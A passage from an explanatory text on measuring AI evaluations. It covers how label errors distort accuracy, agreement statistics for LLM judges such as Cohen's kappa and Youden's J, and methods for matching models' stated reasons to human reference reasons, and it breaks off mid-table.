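The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. With *e* = 5%, a model that is truly 97% accurate has a measured accuracy of 92.3%. A model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score higher than the formula predicts, and even higher than a perfect model.

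Wrong labels lower measured recall much more when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are real violations and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. On average, 47.5 of the 950 harmless posts are then labelled "violation", as are 47.5 of the 50 real violations. A perfect model flags the 50 real violations, which include only 47.5 of the 95 posts labelled "violation", so its measured recall is 50%.

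A label error rate of 5% is realistic. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average of 3.3% for ten commonly used datasets, and over 20% for some others. Vulnerability datasets can be far worse. Ding and colleagues compiled expert checks of functions labelled "vulnerable" in seven existing datasets, and the share that really were vulnerable ranged from 24% to 94%.

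As a model improves, label errors account for a larger share of its measured errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 1% would show an error rate of 5.9%, and wrong labels would cause more than four-fifths of those errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that wrong labels and bad questions accounted for the majority of the models' apparent errors on most of the older benchmarks it re-examined.

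Label errors can also distort comparisons, because they don't affect every model equally. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests systems on picking the right dictionary meaning of a word in context. Rescoring the same answers against corrected labels raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.8 points for the language models, but by only 0.3 to 0.7 points for older, specially trained systems. A language model could therefore score a point lower than an older system on the uncorrected labels and still be more accurate.

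## Measuring a judge's agreement with people

A judge also makes decisions, because it passes or fails each output that it grades. Evaluators can therefore score it much as they score the evaluated model, with people's verdicts on the same outputs as the reference. The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Suppose two judges each grade 100 outputs that a person has also graded:

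| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 88 |
| Person passes, judge fails | 5 | 5 |
| Person fails, judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 45 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |

Judge 1 catches 45 of the 50 outputs that the person failed, while judge 2 catches only 2 of 7. On judge 2's cases, a program that passed everything would agree with the person 93% of the time, more often than judge 2 does.

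Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement expected if both raters kept their own pass rates but handed out verdicts at random:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Judge 2 and the person each pass 93% of outputs. By chance they would both pass 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% and both fail 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.87 and kappa is 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23. For judge 1, *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

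Other scores look at the outputs people passed separately from those they failed:

| Score | Definition | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of correct outputs that the judge passes | 45/50 = 90% | 88/93 = 95% |
| Specificity | Share of incorrect outputs that the judge fails | 45/50 = 90% | 2/7 = 29% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 90% | 62% |
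| Youden's J | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

"Correct" means that the person passed the output. J equals kappa in both columns only because each judge passes as many outputs as the person does. Judge 2's specificity is very uncertain because it is based on seven outputs, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 64%.

### Kappa depends on the mix of cases

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% on every set of outputs, its raw agreement is always 90% and its J is always 0.80. But its kappa changes with the share of outputs that are correct. It is 0.80 if half are correct, 0.51 if 93% are, and 0.14 if 99% are. So a low kappa can mean that the judge is poor or that few of the outputs were incorrect.

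The same thing happens when people are compared with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether particular steps of legal reasoning occurred in models' answers about European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed 97% of the time, but their Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was 0.14. The two figures are consistent if the annotators marked a step as present about 98% of the time. The paper reasonably attributes the low kappa to this imbalance, but the 97% doesn't show that the annotators could recognise a missing step, because they had hardly any to recognise.

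Many papers describe kappa values with a 1977 scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and 0.20 or less is "slight". The judge above would drop from "substantial" to "slight" on this scale even though it makes no new kinds of mistakes.

### Coefficients that repeat each other

Papers often print several agreement coefficients side by side, as if each confirmed the others. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five of them are the same number when verdicts are simply pass or fail: Pearson's *r*, Spearman's *ρ*, Kendall's *τ*-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's *ρ*, for example, is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks, and with only two possible values, ranking just rescales them. If *a* is the number of outputs both pass, *d* the number both fail, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, the shared value is

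*φ* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Kappa is never further from zero than *φ*, and the two are equal when the judge and the person pass the same share of outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat the gap between them as a measure of how far the judge's pass rate has drifted from the person's. But the gap can be small even when the pass rates clearly differ. In their example, the person passes 50 of 100 outputs and the judge passes 60, but kappa is 0.400 and *φ* is 0.408, a difference of only 0.008. Reporting the two pass rates would show the drift much more clearly.

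Neither coefficient shows whether a judge is strict or lenient. The judge in that example passes 20 outputs that the person failed and fails 10 that the person passed. Swapping those two numbers turns a lenient judge into a strict one, but accuracy, F1, kappa and *φ* all stay the same. Readers can see the difference only if an evaluation reports the four counts, or at least sensitivity and specificity.

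"Can't tell" answers affect kappa as they affect accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate kappa in three ways for the 100-case table in which both the person and the model sometimes abstain. They get 0.416 when they drop the undecided cases, 0.394 when they count "can't tell" as a fail, and 0.370 when they treat it as a third answer. They also point out that a kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains on 40% of cases isn't comparable to the same kappa from one that abstains on 5%.

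If a judge grades several criteria, kappa also depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine an easy criterion that most outputs meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that few meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa above 0.8. The pooled figure is higher because the judge's tendency to pass most outputs on the easy criterion and fail most on the hard one counts as agreement beyond chance.

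### Twenty-one judges and the problem of ties

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench records people's preferences, including ties. JudgeBench tests whether the judge can find the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench tests whether it can tell a chosen answer from a rejected one.

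On MT-Bench, judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51, a gap of about 34 points. If the labels are balanced, chance accounts for at most 15 of those points, because agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.70 with two labels and 0.77 with three. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figures leave out and kappa appears to include as a third label. The two figures seem to describe different sets of cases, so we can learn little about either by subtracting one from the other.

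On RewardBench, where the reference labels contain no ties, the raw agreement and kappa figures do fit together. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. RewardBench also shows kappa's weakness in an extreme form. The benchmark is normally loaded with the better answer first in every pair, so the reference label is always "first" and every judge gets a kappa of zero, however good it is. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the 21 kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

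A good result on one benchmark did not guarantee a good result on another. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.28, near the bottom, while Claude's was 0.88. Evaluators therefore need to test a judge on the task it will grade. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores may not apply to the same judges with reasoning turned on.

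### Repeatability and correctness

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times and found that Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 but changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was swapped.

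High repeatability is unsurprising here because every run used a temperature of 0, at which a model almost always picks its most probable next word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a temperature of 1, which allows more variation, and found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with other judges 76% of the time. Taking the majority of several runs can reduce random variation, but it doesn't remove bias that the runs share.

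In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers switched order from 65.0% to 77.5%. But they warned that high consistency "may not imply high accuracy" and kept the original prompt. A judge that compares one explanation with a reference has no pair to swap, but it can still make a consistent mistake, such as failing every explanation that uses unfamiliar terms.

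### Fifty-four judges against three people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up closer to grading against a reference. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 language models did the same task. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801.

Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the average human score, and 36 judges met this threshold. A judge that marks every answer too low by the same amount can still have a perfect correlation, so they also calculated each judge's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' kappas with each other. Twenty-three judges came within one standard deviation of the human average, and four exceeded it by more than one standard deviation.

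The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so the cut-off is fragile. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754.

Han and colleagues call the top four judges "super-consistent", but the judges' kappas were 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the human 0.801, so there may be no real difference to explain. They leave open whether these judges are more reliable than individual people or just ignore subtleties. The first is at least possible, because if two people each independently get 10% of pass-or-fail cases wrong, they agree with each other 82% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

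### The case for Youden's J

Collot and colleagues start from what evaluators usually want a judge for, which is to compare models. If a model's true accuracy is *θ*, the expected share of its outputs that the judge passes is

sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

The difference between these shares for two models is J times the true difference. With a J of 0.80, a true gap of ten points shows up as eight. With a J of 0, every model gets the same score. Evaluators can use the same relation to correct scores for judge error. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting it because it looks like ordinary accuracy.

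Other scores can favour a different judge. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 break a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless responses flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 45% | 47% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and kappa (calculated from the same counts), but judge A scores higher on J. Judge A preserves 61% of the true difference between two models, compared with 49% for judge B.

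The two judges in this example are closer than they look, because judge A flags more responses and so its scores vary more from sample to sample. At violation rates near 8.3%, judge A would need only about 2% fewer responses than judge B to detect a small difference between two models. J measures how much of that difference remains in a judge's scores, but how easily an evaluator can detect it also depends on how much the scores vary.

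Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so many were useless. The advantage may well be smaller when all the candidate judges are decent. The argument for balanced accuracy also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades.

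One objection to kappa is that it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should match the truth. This objection holds when the reference is a verified fact. When the reference is a set of human verdicts that are open to dispute, sensitivity and specificity are still useful, as long as readers treat them as rates of matching those particular people.

### Auditing by the judge's verdict

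A common way to check a judge is to have people grade a sample of the outputs it passed and a sample of those it failed. The vulnerability study did this with 200 MATCH verdicts and 200 MISMATCH verdicts. Such an audit measures predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of the judge's passes that people confirm, and the negative predictive value is the share of its fails that they confirm. The audit doesn't directly give sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of people's passes and fails that the judge matches.

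Suppose people audit equal numbers of a judge's passes and fails, and confirm 90% of each. If the judge passed 2,000 out of 4,000 outputs, about 1,800 of those are correct, and so are about 200 of the 2,000 it failed. Its sensitivity is 1,800/2,000, or 90%. But if the judge passed only 400 of the 4,000, about 360 of those are correct, and so are about 360 of the 3,600 it failed. Its sensitivity is then 360/720, or 50%, which means it wrongly fails half of all correct outputs. The audit gives a kappa of 0.80 in both cases.

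An evaluator can recover sensitivity from the audit by adding the share of all outputs that the judge passed, *q*. With PPV and NPV for the positive and negative predictive values,

sensitivity = PPV × *q* / (PPV × *q* + (1 − NPV) × (1 − *q*))

Predictive values also change with the mix of cases, just as precision does for the evaluated model. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% when half the outputs are correct, but only 50% when a tenth are. If an evaluator audits the judge on a strong model's outputs, the judge's passes may be less trustworthy for a weak model.

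People also need to grade the audited outputs without seeing the judge's verdict. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test for social bias in conversations, agreement between people's majority vote and the judge was initially 0.79. It rose to 0.97 after the annotators reviewed only the cases where they had differed from the judge, this time seeing its label and rationale and deciding whether the label was acceptable. The figure could hardly have fallen, because nobody reopened the cases where they already agreed. The paper warns against reading the second figure as an independent measure of agreement.

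### The alternative annotator test

None of these scores comes with a threshold at which a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can take the place of a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 cases, and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each case, compare how well the judge and that annotator agree with the remaining people.
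2. Calculate the share of cases where the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share where the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test statistically whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, *ε*. If so, the judge "wins" against that annotator.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

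Suppose Ann and Ben pass an explanation, Cal fails it, and the judge passes it. With Cal set aside, the judge agrees with both Ann and Ben, while Cal agrees with neither, so the judge does better than Cal. With Ann set aside, the judge and Ann each agree with Ben but not with Cal, so they tie.

The allowance, *ε*, accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person, and its value strongly affects the result. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with *ε* below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with *ε* above 0.3. They suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The allowance is therefore larger on tasks where expert judgment probably matters most.

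Lopsided labels can distort this test too. In one task, people rated whether summaries were consistent with their source, and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral's small open model was the only model to pass. It also gave mostly top scores, but its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to cases with rare labels. They also prove that a judge gets a perfect score by always predicting the annotators' majority vote, whether or not the majority is right.

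### Can a judge replace people if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other?

This argument for using judges goes back to Zheng and colleagues. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 81%. Evaluators still use the argument. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chat models for harmful patterns of interaction, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people. It concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The kappa between people is based on 90 comparisons. Raw agreement was 86.7% between the judge and people and 88.9% between people, but with samples this small the true difference could be about ten points.

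The argument has some force, because equal agreement can mean equal accuracy. Suppose two people each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of each other, so they agree 82% of the time. If a judge's mistakes are also independent and go in both directions, it can agree with them 82% of the time only if it too is wrong in 10% of cases.

But a judge's mistakes may all be in the same direction. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct. Each person fails 50 correct outputs and passes 50 incorrect ones. The judge fails no correct outputs but passes 100 incorrect ones.

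| | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The judge's J is also the same as a person's, at 0.80. But each person reports 500 correct outputs, because their wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, while the judge reports 600. Grading more outputs won't help, because the judge will still overstate the score by ten points. The problem shows in the judge's sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 80%, and in the pass rates.

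In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and two judges marked models' answers to riddles from many language communities. Kappa was 0.80 between people and 0.79 to 0.81 between the judges and people, so by agreement alone the judges could have replaced people. However, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors and were lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers, so a second judge would not have caught those mistakes.

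People and judges can also make the same mistake. If a confident but wrong explanation convinces both, their agreement counts in the judge's favour. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a revised version of the alternative annotator test, notes that such shared mistakes limit every test that uses human labels as its reference. In some of its simulations where annotators had their own biases, the original test passed inferior models more often than its stated error rate allows.

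Even a judge that is as good as one person may be worse than the process it replaces. If three people each err independently on 10% of cases, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. Replacing them with a judge that is wrong on 10% would more than triple the errors.

The result also depends on which people the evaluator asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so their ratings were not just noise. The experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did.

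## How stated reasons are matched to reference reasons

Agreement statistics show how often a judge and a person reach the same verdict, but that verdict depends on what the judge has to look for. The same explanation can pass under one set of instructions and fail under another. Three designs are common:

| Design | What the judge answers | Result for one case |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Does the explanation give the same reason as the reference? | Match or mismatch |
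| Checklist | Does the explanation meet this criterion? (once per criterion) | Share of the available points |
| Paired claims | How well does each reference reason match one of the model's reasons? | Share of the reference reasons found |

### One overall verdict

The MATCH or MISMATCH verdict in the vulnerability study is of this kind, and it suits a bug with a single cause. Lu and colleagues report that experts who audited a sample of the verdicts overturned 1.5% of the MATCHes and 9% of the MISMATCHes. In that sample, the judge was more often too strict than too lenient.

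A one-word verdict can't show that an explanation is partly right. For example, a report on `get_conn_text` might correctly identify the over-long read by `strncpy` but also wrongly blame `sprintf`. The verdict would reflect only one of these claims.

A judge that gives an overall verdict can also overlook a contradiction. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a vulnerability report whose parts contradicted each other. A judge that assessed the report as a whole rated it free of errors, while a program that checked it stage by stage caught the contradiction. According to the paper, the judge took the report to be coherent because each part sounded correct.

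### A checklist of criteria

With a checklist, experts write criteria for each case in advance, and the judge answers yes or no to each one. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this design in *MoReBench*. They recruited 53 specialists in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. A second expert reviewed every checklist. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

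In one dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas is close to a summit where it could collect valuable medical data. Alex, the team's most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Alex's friend Maya, a physiologist, wants to continue. The checklist has 20 criteria, including these (shortened):

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sums up the conflict between the research and a team member's safety | +3 |
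| Considers that others may be in danger if the strongest climber is ill | +3 |
| Considers that turning back puts grant funding at risk | +2 |
| States a clear conclusion, to push on or to turn back | +3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 |

An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. Two experts who graded the same answers by hand agreed with a kappa of 0.75.

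A checklist allows partial credit and shows which points an answer left out. But it rewards coverage, which isn't the same as good reasoning. The positive criteria for the Himalayan case add up to 45 points. An answer that argued for turning back purely because of the danger to the climbers would lose 11 of them by leaving out the grant, the team's professional reputation and Maya's wishes. Readers would disagree about whether that answer is incomplete or focused.

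Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion. In three model families, the smaller of the two models tested scored higher, and Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models write out more of their reasoning. To adjust for length, they calculated a second score by multiplying the first by 1,000 and dividing it by the average length of the model's answers in characters. On this score, the larger model did better in all three families. The correction is crude, because a model that averages 2,000 characters has its score halved even if every sentence is relevant.

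### Splitting reasons into claims and pairing them

The third design breaks both explanations into single claims and looks for pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built a system of this kind called MetaJudge. The models it evaluates are themselves acting as judges. Each one sees a user's request and two responses, predicts which response human experts preferred, and lists its reasons. MetaJudge then grades those reasons in four steps:

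1. **Extract the human reasons.** These come from HelpSteer3, a collection of over 40,000 human comparisons that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments into lists of separate claims, each about one specific problem, and dropped vague remarks and duplicates. The test set has 1,000 cases with three to seven claims each, 4.37 on average.
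2. **Collect the model's reasons.** Every model gives a list of the same length, such as five reasons, with the most important first.
3. **Score the matches.** Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 Plus, scores how well a model's reason matches a human one, from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it makes the same point with the same key conditions, 0.25 if it only touches on part of the point, and 0 if it contradicts the point or is too vague to locate the problem.
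4. **Pair the reasons.** Each human reason can pair with at most one model reason, and each model reason with at most one human reason. This stops a model from earning credit for several human reasons with one broad statement.

If *s*ᵢⱼ is the match score between human reason *i* and model reason *j*, the total for a case is the highest sum that any allowed pairing can reach:

*S* = max Σ *s*ᵢⱼ

Suppose people gave two reasons, the model gave two, and the match scores are as follows:

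| | Model reason 1 | Model reason 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reason 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Human reason 2 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Pairing the first stated reason with the first reference reason, and the second with the second, gives 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00. Swapping the pairings gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50, so *S* is 1.50.

Finding the best pairing requires all four scores, but MetaJudge's printed prompt has the judge return only the best match for each human reason. In this example, the judge would return model reason 1 both times, which isn't enough information to find the better pairing. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a later system with a similar design, the prompt has the judge return the full grid of scores, and ordinary code works out the pairing.

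Rationale consistency, the measure that Wang, Liu and colleagues report, is the average share of human reasons that a model finds. If case *k* has *m*ₖ human reasons and a total of *S*ₖ, then over *N* cases

rationale consistency = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ/*m*ₖ

### The same choice for different reasons

One printed example compares two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. A user asked for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B, and so did both models. But their reasons differed:

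| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the "play in advance" message | Found | Missed |
| **Share found** | **3/4 = 75%** | **0/4 = 0%** |

o3 wrote that at least two of the ads in A are 110 to 120 characters long. This is correct, since two of them have 119 and 120. o3-mini noticed only that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters" and that A doesn't mention the limit. It also praised B's emoji and clear labels.

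The zero is strict. o3-mini mentioned the character limit, and a more generous judge could have given it 0.25 for that, raising its score to 6%. The gap between the models would still be very large.

### Nineteen models and a second evaluator

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models. Their accuracy at predicting the preferred response ranged only from roughly 76% to 82%, but their rationale consistency varied much more. The highest consistency scores were only about 0.4, and o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's despite similar accuracy.

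It's hard to say how bad 0.4 is without knowing what a person would score. In another printed case, a user falsely claims that a politician admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and three annotators compare two replies. GPT-5 merged their comments into three reasons. One annotator's printed comment contains only one of these reasons, so that annotator would have scored 1/3. Because the reference combines what three people noticed, a single expert might well score below 1, or even below 0.4.

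The scores could also depend on the model that does the matching. To test this, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The two sets of model averages were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean they lie exactly on a straight line). The researchers conclude that the choice of matching model has little effect on the measure.

An R² close to 1 between two evaluators' average scores for each model is good evidence that the scores are reproducible, but the evaluators can agree because they share a bias. If both gave too much credit to reasons written in confident technical language, they would both rank models that write that way too high, and R² could still be close to 1. Averages also hide disagreements about individual matches, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out.

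People have to check the matches themselves to find a shared bias. Wang, Liu and colleagues inspected 93 of the extracted lists by hand, but they don't report checking the match scores this way. At least one printed match looks wrong, because the two complaints are about different things. In a programming case, the human complaint was that a suggested option turns off all added imports instead of only the unwanted ones. The model's complaint was that the response doesn't mention that imports might need to be adjusted by hand.

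### Reason recall and reason precision

Rationale consistency is a form of recall. If people gave *m* reasons, the model gave *g*, and the best pairing has a total of *S*, then

reason recall = *S*/*m*

reason precision = *S*/*g*

Recall is the share of the human reasons that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's reasons that match a human one. Scoring by recall alone rewards long lists, because an extra reason can raise *S* but never lower it. Suppose people gave four reasons, and a model also gives four, two of which match. Its recall and precision are both 50%. If it adds six generic reasons and one of them matches, its recall rises to 75% while its precision falls to 30%.

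A fixed list length removes this advantage, which is why MetaJudge uses one. But it makes precision almost meaningless. If every model must give five reasons, the highest possible scores depend on how many reasons people gave:

| Human reasons | Highest recall | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 71% | 100% |

A model that must give five reasons when there are only four human reasons has to add one that can't match anything, even if it finds all four. Because the model always gives five reasons, its precision equals its recall times *m*/5, where *m* is the number of human reasons. For any single case, precision therefore adds no information about the model beyond what recall provides.

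Precision becomes useful when models choose the length of their explanations. In that case, *EnGRICH* combines it with recall in an F1 score, equal to 2*S*/(*m* + *g*). In the example above, the four-reason list has an F1 of 50% and the ten-reason list has 43%, so padding the list now lowers the score.

### Four hard cases

In a creative-writing case, the annotators complained that a story had two characters called Hinata, drifted into romance and barely described its setting. The output from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 0.25 for stating that the story "has a Hinata dragon" and nothing for stating that the other story had "a better plot" and was "more descriptive". Its total was 0.25/3, or 8%. Giving no credit for such broad reasons makes sense, because "a better plot" could be said of almost any pair of stories. An explanation that general would also fail under Lu and colleagues' rules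 for an overall verdict.

A stated reason can usually be more specific than the reference reason and still match it. For example, o3's "110 to 120 characters" counts as a match for the less specific human reason. Problems arise when the two lists divide the same point differently. If the reference reason is "B contains spelling mistakes" and the model lists two mistakes separately, one-to-one pairing gives credit for only one of them. The other lowers the model's precision, even though it is correct and relevant.

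A judge that looks only for shared topics would wrongly match two reasons that cite the same fact but draw opposite conclusions from it. In the Thatcher case, one reply suggested that a minister may have called himself "mesmerized" by her and explained that this would be a metaphor. The annotators called this discussion irrelevant, while DeepSeek-R1 praised it, so MetaJudge correctly gave DeepSeek-R1's reason no credit.

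Checklists are especially prone to this problem when a criterion names a fact without its implication. For example, the report that describes the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice would meet the criterion "mentions the `strncpy` call" but not "identifies the `strncpy` call as the fault". Similarly, an answer could meet the Himalayan checklist's criterion of identifying Alex as the strongest climber while arguing that Alex is strong enough to go on.

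A model can give a valid reason that is missing from the reference. Another user wanted a list of moves for a video-game character named Valencia. One of the models that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained listed two misspellings in response B, "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia". Both mistakes are real, but neither was among the three human reasons, and the model scored 0. With recall, such a reason adds nothing to the score and takes up a place in the list. With precision, it counts as an error, just as an invented reason would.

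Separate scores for support and contradiction can distinguish a reason that is missing from the reference from one that contradicts it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. One score measures how much of the human explanation the judge's explanation covers, and two others measure how far the human explanation supports or contradicts the judge's sentences. A true reason that the human explanation omits should score low on both support and contradiction, while a reason that reverses the human explanation should score high on contradiction.

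In a test of whether the classifier could infer people's verdicts from their explanations, it was right 81% to 88% of the time in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba. The benchmark therefore leaves Yoruba out of these averages.

### Rubrics where no single decision is right

Moral dilemmas have no reference label. The checklist (often called a rubric) for the Himalayan dilemma gives three points for a clear conclusion, whether to push on or turn back, so only the reasoning is left to grade. This works only if the checklist doesn't favour either conclusion.

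Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 dilemmas. One group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned conclusion in each dilemma, and another group argued for the opposite conclusion. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

But this test could easily miss a bias. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, a rubric that favours turning back would help the first group in some dilemmas and the second group in others. The two averages would tend to be about equal even if every rubric favoured one side. A better test would measure the size of the gap within each dilemma.

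The same figures give a rough idea of what experts score. Even careful arguments by specialists scored well below 1, so a model that scores below 100 isn't necessarily worse than an expert.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the rubrics make models look worse than they are, partly because many criteria are too specific. Rubric writers were instructed to write criteria that fit most good answers rather than one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria examined broke this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

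More general criteria are easier to meet, which explains part of that rise. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 11.7 points to 7.6. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 89.5 under the new criteria, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the small model reasons about these dilemmas nearly as well as GPT-5.4 or the new criteria no longer separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

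Zhu and Lazar also object that the rubrics leave out valid considerations. They had 11 models write their own rubrics for 100 dilemmas and compared these with the human ones. They found 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the human ones. Some of the models' additions were substantive, such as points about deception or dignity. But the largest group, 2,559, concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar accept that advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration.

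Zhu and Lazar also found that models cover more of the human criteria when they write a rubric than when they answer the dilemma. GPT-5.4's rubrics captured 88% of the human criteria by weight, while its answers scored 68%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the figures were 86% and 54%. They conclude that models can identify more of the relevant considerations than they include in their answers.

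That is plausible, but like any measure of recall, the comparison deducts nothing for irrelevant criteria, and the instructions ask for 20 to 50 criteria. Llama's rubrics even captured more than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which captured 84%, so a long list of fairly standard considerations may be enough to score well.

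## Correct decisions with wrong reasons

Once a judge has compared a model's reasons with the reference, each case has two results. The decision is right or wrong, and the reasons match or don't. Counting the four combinations gives a joint table. For the vulnerability study by Lu and colleagues, it looks like this:

| | Reasons match | Reasons don't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
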